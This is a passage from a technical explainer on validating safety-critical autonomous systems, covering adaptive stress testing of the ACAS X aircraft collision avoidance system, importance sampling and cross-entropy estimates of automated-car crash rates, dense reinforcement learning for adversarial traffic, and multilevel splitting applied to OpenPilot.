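2. When it reaches a situation outside the tree, it adds that situation as a new node.
3. It completes the run with random seeds, which produce disturbances as often as the disturbance model would.
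4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average score of every seed it used in the tree. It also stores the best complete run so far.

At a node with $N$ visits, the agent picks the existing seed with the highest value of

$$
Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},
$$

where $Q$ is the seed's average score, $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $c$ was 100. After 100 visits, a seed tried 4 times gets a bonus of 107 and one tried 25 times gets 43. The agent will choose the less familiar seed unless its average score is more than 64 points worse. A second rule limits the number of different seeds at a node to about $0.5N^{0.85}$, because an agent that always tried new seeds would never learn which ones were good.

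The tree lets the agent keep a useful disturbance and build on it. Suppose a collision requires three successive disturbances, each with a probability of one in a hundred. Direct sampling needs a million runs on average to produce all three. A search that could identify each disturbance as useful when it appeared would need about 300. This is the ideal case, because an early manoeuvre may not change the miss distance until much later in the run.

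However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the agent cannot make a turn slightly tighter, as hill climbing would. With 2,000 simulations, the second rule allows about 320 different seeds for the first second, or about six simulations per seed. Along most branches, chance must therefore determine much of a 50-second encounter.

### Encounters between two aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations from the radar-based model and ran 2,000 simulations from each, with a limit of 50 seconds. Both aircraft carried the same prototype of ACAS Xa. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots obeyed each first advisory after exactly five seconds and later ones after three. The only random elements were how the pilots flew when no advisory was in force, and their turns and airspeed during an advisory.

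The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the 100 starting situations. This does not mean the failure probability is 18 per cent, because the agent chose the disturbances. The other 82 situations were not necessarily safe.

In several of the collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. Suppose one aircraft is 200 feet above another and descending at 50 feet per second when ACAS X advises its pilot to climb. In the five seconds before the pilot responds, the aircraft descends 250 feet. This puts it 50 feet below the other aircraft, and climbing now takes it back towards the other's altitude. In one encounter from the search, ACAS X then reversed its advice, but the pilot's second delay left too little time and the near collision came at 36 seconds.

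Other failures involved a fast turn, which shortens the time available and forces ACAS X to estimate a rapidly changing path. In one, an aircraft turned at about 1.5 times the standard rate while the other descended steeply. Some pilots in the simulation manoeuvred against the advisory during the five-second delay before obeying it, though ACAS X resolved most such cases. In another group, two level aircraft were about to pass safely when one accelerated sharply towards the other's altitude. Most of the collisions had several causes.

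Lee and colleagues judged many of these manoeuvres to be even rarer than the encounter model implied. A real crew would usually have received a traffic advisory first and would be unlikely to climb suddenly towards an aircraft they had been warned about, but the simulator did not include this effect. ACAS X could alert earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. The designers would need to know how often the manoeuvres occur to weigh this trade-off.

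Modeling pilots as perfectly obedient creates an error in the other direction. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an industry feature about TCAS, refers to a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly to resolution advisories. The search could not find collisions caused by such responses, because the disturbance model gave those responses zero probability.

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with direct sampling on a laptop, giving both the same computing time. Tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while direct sampling found none. Tree search was clearly better on these 100 starting situations, but direct sampling may not always fail. At the near-collision rate in the large Lincoln Laboratory simulations, 200,000 independent encounters would contain about 35. However, those simulations used a later prototype and drew a new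 starting situation for each encounter, and some starting situations are probably far more dangerous than others.

### Three aircraft

Lee and colleagues simulated encounters between three aircraft that started on a circle and headed for its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search ran 1,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations and found 25 near collisions. Some were due to a flaw in how ACAS X units coordinated their advice. The units exchanged messages in pairs to settle which aircraft should climb and which should descend. Normally an aircraft that received contradictory messages from the other two stayed level while they moved around it. In these encounters all three received contradictory messages, so ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate and they gained no separation.

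The developers already knew about this flaw, which also affected TCAS. Its rediscovery is good evidence that the search can find real design problems without access to the program's internal workings. It is weaker evidence of how common such problems are, because the starting situations came from a geometrical construction rather than radar data.

### ACAS X against TCAS

A new system may be safer overall and still fail in situations that the old one handled. Differential adaptive stress testing looks for such cases by running two simulations in parallel with the same seeds, one with the system under test and the other with a baseline. The agent receives a bonus if the system under test fails and a penalty of the same size if the baseline fails.

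Lee and colleagues ran this search from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs, from 10 starting situations, in which aircraft with ACAS X had a near collision and aircraft with TCAS did not. When they swapped the systems' roles, they found 39 runs from 22 starting situations. They considered this reassuring because it agrees with the direct simulations. It is better to count starting situations than runs, since several runs from the same situation may be nearly identical. If a starting situation were equally likely to produce either result, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20.

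In one failure, both aircraft were changing altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told them to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could comply. It then strengthened the advice in the same direction, which brought them back together. Under TCAS, the aircraft received no resolution advisory in the same encounter and passed safely, so ACAS X caused the collision, as its drone version did in Bak and Tran's tail-chase case. In other encounters, TCAS prevented the collision by alerting earlier. ACAS X tends to alert late, which spares pilots many unnecessary advisories but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

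TCAS often failed by reversing its advice at the wrong moment. In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude three times because each response came after the situation had changed. ACAS X avoided the collision by alerting slightly earlier and not changing its first advice.

The differential reward does not reliably find the most likely failure, even with a very large $R_E$. If the tested system fails and the baseline does not, the total is

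$$
R_E + d^{(2)} + \log p^{(1)} + \log p^{(2)},
$$

where $d^{(2)}$ is the miss distance in the baseline simulation and the last two terms are the log-likelihoods of the two runs. The miss distance still counts after the agent has found a failure. If it is in feet, an extra 100 feet of separation in the TCAS simulation outweighs a fall in likelihood by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The agent will therefore favour encounters that TCAS handles with plenty of room over likelier ones that it handles narrowly. A constant bonus for a safe baseline run would remove this preference once the agent has found a failure.

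### Likelihood and total risk

Lee and colleagues give the near collision at 36 seconds a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Turn rates and climb rates vary continuously, so any exact sequence of them has probability zero. To get the chance that such an encounter will happen, the density must be multiplied by a range for each disturbance, such as half a degree per second either side of the simulated turn rate.

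Densities also depend on the units. Changing vertical rates from feet per second to feet per minute divides the density of each step by 60, which is a factor of about $10^{64}$ over 36 steps and about $10^{85}$ over 48. A change of units alone could therefore reverse the order of two failures that occur at different times. Lee and colleagues call the density an unnormalised measure of likelihood, and it is a reasonable guide for comparing runs of the same length with the same disturbances. It cannot show that the three-aircraft coordination failure, at $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, is a hundred billion times as likely as the collision at 36 seconds. Discrete disturbances, like the braking car's detections and misses, do not cause this problem.

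Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure provides a bound, because no other failure is more likely. The bound holds for individual runs but does not limit the total risk. A system could have one failure with a probability of one in a million and a million others with a probability of one in 100 million each. The total failure probability would be about 1 per cent, and the most likely failure would account for a ten-thousandth of it. An engineer who repaired only that failure would barely change the risk. In the braking example the most likely failure accounted for 58 per cent, but a system with long runs and many slightly different ways to fail may be closer to this hypothetical one. A tester has to sample many kinds of failure to find out.

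### Pedestrians and a balancing pole

Koren and colleagues describe two other uses. In one, the agent pushes a cart while a neural network tries to balance a pole on it. In the other, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 metres per second, starting 35 metres away, and the agent controls both the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Using the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of a run to guide the search can speed up training significantly.

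The reward in the pedestrian example uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual each disturbance is. For a single variable, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The log-likelihood of a normal distribution falls with the square of this distance. If all other disturbances are at their means, one disturbance of three standard deviations has a total distance of 3, while four disturbances of one standard deviation each have a total of 4. The reward is therefore higher for the single large disturbance. But the squared distances total 9 and 4, so the four small disturbances are about 12 times as likely. An agent with this reward may thus choose one violent swerve over a likelier series of small movements. Squaring the distance in the reward would correct this.

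### ACAS X in 2026

The stress tests were part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which RTCA, an American standards organisation, accepted as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, Maggard (2023) reported that American rules allowed ACAS Xa but that nobody had yet applied to certify equipment under the 2020 standard. In Europe, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of the current version of TCAS. In early 2026, FlightGlobal still described ACAS X as "intended to supersede" TCAS.

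Political interest in ACAS X grew after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. American accident investigators recommended the system for both new and existing aircraft, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by the airline pilots' union ALPA. A bill before the US Congress would require the FAA to draw up a plan for widespread adoption, including any testing still needed for certification. But lawmakers left for their August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final aviation safety bill, as Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports.

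Investigators at the NTSB (2026) reported that a prototype of ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than half in simulations. Installing ACAS Xa on the jet alone would probably have helped less, because both ACAS Xa and TCAS withhold resolution advisories close to the ground. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told a hearing that either system would have given the jet's crew only a traffic alert.

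## Simulated motorway traffic: estimating crash rates with importance sampling

Engineers who have found a system's most likely failure still have to estimate how often the system fails. They can do this by direct sampling, but for a careful automated car that can take hundreds of millions of simulations. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws them from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Researchers at the University of Michigan applied it to automated cars in simulated traffic, first to single lane changes and then to journeys of 25 kilometres.

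### Correcting for the change of distribution

The failure probability is the total likelihood of all failures under the disturbance model $p$. Multiplying and dividing by the proposal $q$ leaves it unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\, \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\, q(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim q}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\, w(\mathbf{x})\big], \qquad w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})} .$$

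The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. The tester draws $n$ runs from $q$, counts each failure as its weight and each safe run as zero, and takes the average. This estimate is correct on average if $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under $p$.

Suppose the braking car's camera misses half the time in the simulator instead of a tenth of the time. Each of the 32 trajectories has probability 1/32, and on average 13 runs in 32 end in a crash. The alternating pattern of detections and misses has probability 0.00729 in real operation, so its weight is 0.00729 × 32, or 0.233. Five misses in a row have a weight of only 0.00032. Over many runs, the weighted crash rate approaches the true crash probability, 0.0126.

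The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim q}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\, w(\mathbf{x})^2\big] - P_{\text{fail}}^2\Big).$$

For the braking car, this gives a relative error of 10 per cent after 1,050 runs, compared with 7,830 for direct sampling. The variance would be zero if every run failed and all the weights were equal. Only one proposal achieves this, the failure distribution:

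$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}} .$$

Every weight then equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run gives its exact value. But writing down this density requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so testers look for a proposal that resembles it.

### How a missed failure can go unnoticed

Take a single disturbance $X$ from a standard normal distribution, and call it a failure if $X$ exceeds 4. The probability is $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, and direct sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a relative error of 10 per cent. If the tester moves the centre of the distribution to 4, half the draws are failures. The weight is $e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.00034 at $x = 4$ and falls quickly beyond it. The squared relative error of one draw is

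$$\frac{e^{16}\, P(X > 8)}{P(X > 4)^2} - 1 \approx 4.5,$$

so about 450 draws are enough.

If values below −4 are failures too, the true probability doubles. With the same proposal, a draw below −4 lies more than eight standard deviations from the centre, which happens about six times in $10^{16}$ draws. The tester will almost certainly see only the failures above 4 and report $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. The estimate is still correct on average, but that is no help in practice. A draw at −4 would have a weight of 26 billion and raise the estimated probability to about 59 million. Reducing the true relative error to 10 per cent would take about $10^{17}$ draws, far more than direct sampling needs.

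A common precaution, called defensive importance sampling, is to take some of the draws from the disturbance model itself. If half the draws come from $p$, no weight can exceed 2, and the number of draws needed for a true 10 per cent error falls to about 1.6 million, the same as for direct sampling. But with only 450 draws, the tester would still almost always miss the failures below −4. Centring half the draws on 4 and half on −4 gives a 10 per cent error with 450 draws, but the tester has to know that there are two failure regions.

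### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal by repeating three steps. The tester samples runs from the current proposal, keeps the worst of them, and refits the proposal to those, giving each run its importance weight. The refitted parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i\, \in\, \text{worst runs}} w(\mathbf{x}_i) \log q_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i).$$

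Once the worst runs are all failures, this brings $q_\theta$ as close to the failure distribution $q^*$ as its shape allows. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(q^*/q_\theta)$ over $q^*$.

On the one-sided example, with a large sample in each round and the worst tenth kept, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Keep draws above | New centre |
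|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

In the third round, more than a tenth of the draws are failures, so the tester keeps all the failures. A final centre of 4.23 works about as well as 4. Multilevel splitting also approaches a rare failure through less extreme events, but it does not require fitting a proposal.

The method can sample one group of failures and miss another, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) found in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Their simplest test system was a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it. The controller fails if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees in either direction. A cross-entropy proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction, and over ten trials its estimates averaged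 54 per cent below the true probability. The estimates varied by only 5 percentage points, so repeating the trial would not have revealed the error.

### Cars that cut in

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, used the cross-entropy method to estimate how often an automated car would hit a vehicle that cuts in front of it. Their data covered 403,581 lane changes, recorded by cameras on 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In about 174,000 of these, or one every 7.64 miles, the gap behind the vehicle cutting in was shrinking.

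Zhao and colleagues described each lane change by three numbers: the speed of the vehicle cutting in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. They fitted curves to the reciprocals of the gap and the time to collision, so dangerous lane changes lay in the tails. The proposal distribution changed these two curves and left the speeds as they were. The simulated car under test had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance, and emergency braking modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. Zhao and colleagues warned that the simulation might not represent the production system well.

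They estimated the rates of crashes, moderate-to-fatal injuries and conflicts, in which the car comes too close to the other vehicle. The table gives the distance needed for an 80 per cent confidence interval extending 20 per cent either side of the estimate:

| Event | Miles without acceleration | Miles with acceleration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
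| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of the speed-up. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from simulating only the few seconds of each lane change and skipping the miles between them, which a tester could also do with direct sampling. If each crash simulation covered about the same distance as each conflict simulation, importance sampling contributed a factor of roughly 70 for crashes.

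The refitted proposals also showed which variable mattered for each type of event. For conflicts, the cross-entropy method made small gaps more common and barely changed the time to collision. For crashes, it made short times to collision more common and barely changed the gaps, because the emergency brake responds to the time to collision.

Two follow-ups relaxed the assumptions about the data. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) replaced the single fitted curves with more flexible ones made of several pieces. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) rejected the earlier assumption that the variables are independent and modelled them jointly. The joint model has many more parameters, which makes the cross-entropy method inefficient, so the paper built the proposal differently.

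### Why weights degenerate

A lane change described by three numbers is a small problem. A journey has many vehicles and thousands of time steps, and the weight of a run is a product over all of them:

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)} .$$

Suppose the disturbance at each step is normal, and the proposal shifts its centre by half a standard deviation. After 100 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the typical weight is about 0.000004. Half of the average comes from runs with weights above 268,000, which occur about once in 3.5 million runs. With ten thousand runs, the tester will almost certainly see none of them and get an average that is much too low.

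A proposal closer to the failure distribution would do better, but small mismatches accumulate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, use a known lower bound on the variance of one weighted run:

$$\sigma^2 \ge P_{\text{fail}}^2\big(e^{D} - 1\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the failure distribution and the proposal. If each vehicle adds a similar mismatch at each step, $D$ grows in proportion to the number of vehicles and steps, and the variance grows exponentially.

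### Adversarial only at critical moments

Feng and colleagues avoided most of this growth by drawing most manoeuvres from their natural distribution. Each of these manoeuvres has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the spread of the weights. Few manoeuvres need to change, because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries in motor vehicle crashes occurred in crashes of one or two vehicles.

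They first built natural traffic from recorded motorway driving in Michigan. Once a second, each vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The probabilities are the frequencies with which real drivers chose each manoeuvre in a similar situation. The program then scores each possible manoeuvre by its criticality, which is its natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. Since that car is a black box, the chance comes from a simpler driving model. Only the vehicle with the highest total criticality deviates from natural behaviour, and only when that total is above a threshold. Its manoeuvre comes from

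$$q(u \mid s) = \varepsilon\, p(u \mid s) + (1 - \varepsilon)\, \frac{\text{criticality of } u}{\text{total criticality}} ,$$

where the first term is a defensive share of natural driving.

Suppose a driver would cut in with probability 0.001, no other manoeuvre is dangerous, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The simulated driver now cuts in about half the time. Cutting in divides the run's weight by about 500, and not cutting in doubles it.

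The car under test ran one of two driving programs, the first built from standard traffic models and the second trained by reinforcement learning. Each test lasted 400 metres. In natural traffic the first program crashed about once in 513,000 miles and the second about once in 1.54 million, compared with once in 479,000 for American drivers on highways. Bringing the confidence interval within 30 per cent of the estimate took 87,400 tests of the first program in the adjusted traffic and 43.9 million in natural traffic, about 500 times as many. For the second program it took 23,200 tests in the adjusted traffic and 141 million in natural traffic, about 6,000 times as many. The adjustment changed fewer than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near the car.

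The speed-up is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests of the second program ten times, the average number of tests needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, depending on $\varepsilon$, compared with 23,200 in the main experiment. A rule that stops testing once the apparent error is small can stop too early if the runs with large weights have not yet occurred.

The method also depends on the tests being short. The program made about 6.5 adjustments per mile for the first car, or fewer than two in 400 metres. At that rate, a 25-kilometre commute would contain about 100. In the invented example, each adjusted moment without a cut-in doubles the weight, and 100 doublings would ruin the estimate.

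### Dense reinforcement learning

To test longer journeys, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when the traffic should turn adversarial (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The paper was the cover story of *Nature* on 23 March 2023, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) by CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the work.

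The criticality score still selects the vehicle and its dangerous manoeuvre. The network sets only the probability that the vehicle carries it out, which replaces the fixed $\varepsilon$. A safe run earns a reward of zero, and a crash earns

$$-\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})} \cdot \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q_b(\mathbf{x})},$$

where $q$ is the proposal in training and $q_b$ is the distribution that generated the training runs. Averaged over those runs, the second denominator cancels and leaves $-\int_{\text{fail}} p^2/q$, which is the negative of the term that determines the variance of the estimate. Maximising the reward therefore minimises the variance.

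Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because almost every second of driving is uneventful, so the few informative moments are lost in noise. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the steps that could not lead to a crash within a short time, such as a second, and joins the rest together. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on a simpler task, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible. Deleting 99.3 per cent of the steps let the network learn, while a network trained on all the steps made no progress.

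When Feng and colleagues generated the training runs with the proposal being trained, the crash rate estimated from the resulting traffic was too low. This looks like the problem of the two tails, since a proposal that stops producing one kind of crash is no longer penalized for missing it. They therefore kept $q_b$ fixed throughout training.

The table gives the number of tests needed to bring the confidence interval within 30 per cent of the estimated crash rate:

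| Simulated road | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 4 kilometres | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three lanes, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

The same trained traffic also worked on a second driving program without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000.

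Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane result against 234 million direct simulations. The crash rate was $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ per test, so the direct simulations contained about 37 crashes. The trained traffic produced about 10,000 in 3.15 million tests. The weighted and direct estimates agreed, overall and for each type of crash. But with 37 crashes, the direct estimate has a relative error of 16 per cent for the total and much more for any single type, so this check might not reveal that a rare type was missing from the trained traffic.

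### A real car among virtual traffic

Direct simulation was feasible for these driving programs, taking between 19 and 65 hours on 500 processor cores in 2021. Running that many tests on a track would be infeasible, so reducing the number of tests matters much more there.

For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The car drove on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on Mcity, an urban test track in Michigan. Both tracks were otherwise empty. A traffic simulator tracked the car's movements and sent it the positions of virtual vehicles. The car reacted to these vehicles as though they were on the road, but hitting one would cause no damage.

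The estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculate that natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, which implies roughly one crash in 700,000 to 830,000 tests. That is too many to run on a track, so neither estimate has been checked directly. If the trained traffic left out one of the ways the Lincoln crashes, 156 tests would give too low a crash rate, and the small estimated error would not reveal the problem. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the tests also could not measure how reliably the car's sensors detect real ones.

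### Proposals that depend on the state

The Michigan methods work partly because the proposal responds to the situation on the road. In the braking-car example, a proposal that does this can reproduce the failure distribution exactly. The simulated camera misses at the first look with probability 0.22. After a detection, it always misses at the next look. After a miss, it misses again with probability 0.39 at the second look, 0.17 at the third, 0.53 at the fourth and 0.10 at the fifth. Every run then crashes with a weight of 0.0126, so one run is enough to estimate the crash probability. Calculating these probabilities requires the chance of a crash from every intermediate state, which is easy for five looks but impossible for most real systems.

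Delecki and colleagues approximate such a proposal with a neural network that takes the current state and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. In each round they simulate new runs from the network and compare each with a stored run. The new run replaces the stored one with probability $\min(1, w'/w)$, where $w'$ is the new run's weight and $w$ is the stored run's. They then refit the network to the stored runs. The weights also give partial credit to near failures, because a search that accepted only failures would rarely find runs to train on.

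They compared the methods on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs in each of ten trials. The table gives the average error relative to the true failure probability, followed by its spread:

| System | Time steps | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
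| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 39% ± 88 | 63% ± 175 | 6% ± 10 |

On the pendulum, the state-dependent proposal found both kinds of failure because it pushes the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans. On the F-16, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. The "true" probabilities each came from 10 million direct simulations. For the pendulum, these produced only about 196 failures, which gives a relative error of 7 per cent, so the experiment cannot distinguish a bias of 4 per cent from none.

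Two methods deal with the missed tail more directly, though these studies don't apply either one to motorway traffic. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals together and penalise overlap so that the proposals spread over separate groups of failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights with a defensive mixture and then derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs.

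The bound is much more conservative than the apparent error. If half the runs come from the disturbance model, a 95 per cent bound after 450 runs cannot fall below 3.8 per cent, which is over a thousand times the estimate in the one-sided example. But the bound tightens quickly with more runs. When Dietrich and colleagues tested an adaptive cruise control system, the gap between the bound and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to the number of runs, compared with roughly the square root of that number under direct sampling.

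### The traffic model

All these estimates depend on the model of traffic. The lane changes that Zhao and colleagues used came from 1.3 million miles of driving. Their results imply about one crash per 1.1 million miles, so the data can have contained only a few lane changes dangerous enough to cause a crash. The estimated crash rate therefore depended mainly on how the fitted curves continued beyond most of the data.

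An exponential curve and a Pareto curve fitted the time to collision almost equally well, and Zhao and colleagues chose the exponential for simplicity. Such a choice can matter a lot in the tail. If both curves have an average of 1 and the Pareto has a shape parameter of 0.1, the probability of exceeding 1 is 0.37 for the exponential and 0.35 for the Pareto, but the probability of exceeding 10 is 13 times as high for the Pareto.

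The 2021 traffic model used observed frequencies instead of fitted curves, but its data contained only about 14,000 lane changes. Feng and colleagues showed that it reproduced the speeds and gaps of real traffic, which is good evidence about ordinary driving but much weaker evidence about the manoeuvres that cause crashes. The model also simplifies driver behaviour. All vehicles choose their manoeuvres simultaneously and independently, and every lane change takes one second. The data cover only dry roads in daylight. No vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, half the rate that Dietrich and colleagues treat as typical hard braking. An emergency stop by the vehicle in front therefore has probability zero, and importance sampling cannot correct this, because any sample containing such a stop would have zero weight.

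Importance sampling lets the tester check some of these assumptions using the same runs, because the disturbance model appears only in the numerator of the weights. The tester can change the model and recalculate the failure probability. The runs in which the braking car's camera missed half the time give a probability of 0.0126 for a real miss rate of 10 per cent, 0.0029 for 5 per cent and 0.058 for 20 per cent. The tester can also vary the frequency of sudden cut-ins if the saved runs contain enough of them. Adding emergency stops would require new simulations.

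## An open-source driving system: estimating crash rates level by level

Importance sampling can miss a whole group of failures if its proposal distribution is poor. Multilevel splitting estimates small probabilities without a proposal or importance weights. The tester starts with ordinary runs, keeps those that came closest to failing, makes varied copies of them, and repeats until the runs fail. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used this method to estimate how often OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for motorways, would crash in simulated traffic.

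### A rare event as a chain of likelier ones

Suppose a safety measure $g(\mathbf{x})$ gives each run a number that falls as the run gets closer to failure, and a run fails if the number is below $\gamma$. The tester sets levels $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_K = \gamma$. Any run below one level is also below all the earlier ones, so

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(g < L_1)\, P(g < L_2 \mid g < L_1) \cdots P(g < L_K \mid g < L_{K-1}).$$

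Five factors of 0.1 make one in 100,000, and a few hundred runs are enough for a fair estimate of each factor.

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951 as a way to estimate how many particles pass through a shield. They split a particle that had crossed part of the shield into several copies, which then moved independently. In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation, which applied the idea to engineering problems with many uncertain inputs. The adaptive version of splitting chooses the levels as it runs. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) credits it to Kahn and Harris and to later work by Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader, among others.

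The adaptive algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw $M$ runs from the disturbance model and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by the safety measure, and set the next level so that a fixed share of them, such as a tenth, lies below it.
3. Discard the other runs and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Change the copies at random, in a way that keeps them below the level and as likely as the disturbance model says they should be.
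5. Return to the second step. Once the next level would fall below $\gamma$, set it to $\gamma$, count the failures, and multiply all the shares together.

*SCARCE* (2026) points out that the last level must match the real definition of failure, or the product will be the probability of some other event.

The fourth step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws from a complicated distribution by making many small random moves. Take the earlier example of a single disturbance $X$ from a standard normal distribution, which causes a failure if it exceeds 4. Suppose the current level is 1.28 and a copy is at 1.5. The algorithm proposes a random change, equally likely in either direction, and accepts the new value $x'$ with probability

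$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right) \text{ if } x' \text{ meets the level, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The algorithm accepts a proposal of 1.35 because it is more likely than 1.5 and meets the level. It accepts 1.9 about half the time, because 1.9 is about half as likely as 1.5. It always rejects 1.1, which is below the level of 1.28, and the copy stays at 1.5. Over many steps, the copy takes values above 1.28 in proportion to their likelihood. The tester has to run a simulation for each proposal to find out whether it meets the level.

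### What it costs

With a tenth of the runs surviving each round, the example needs five levels:

| Level | Chance of exceeding it, given the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.33 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3.09 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 3.72 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.0000317 |

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, give an approximation for the squared relative error that treats the levels as independent:

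$$\sum_{k} \frac{1 - p_k}{p_k M},$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of passing level $k$. Here the sum is $38.2/M$. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 3,800 runs per level, or 19,000 altogether, compared with 3.2 million for direct sampling. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. An event with a probability of one in a billion would take 73,000 runs instead of 100 billion. A well-placed importance sampling proposal needed only 450 draws for the example, but the tester had to know where the failures were.

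These figures assume independent draws, but a copy that has taken only a few steps still resembles its parent, so a hundred copies provide less information than a hundred new runs. If this triples the variance at every level after the first, the example needs about 48,000 runs. Letting each copy take more steps reduces the resemblance, but ten steps per copy would increase the original calculation from 19,000 runs to about 140,000.

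The share of survivors matters less. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends between 0.1 and 0.3. By the formula above, the computation needed to estimate a very small probability varies by only about 10 per cent over that range, but keeping one run in a hundred would roughly triple it.

### OpenPilot in the simulator

By 2019, drivers had installed OpenPilot on more than 4,500 vehicles and driven over 10 million miles with it, but nobody had published rigorous statistics on its safety. Norden and colleagues connected its software to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and treated the whole system as a black box.

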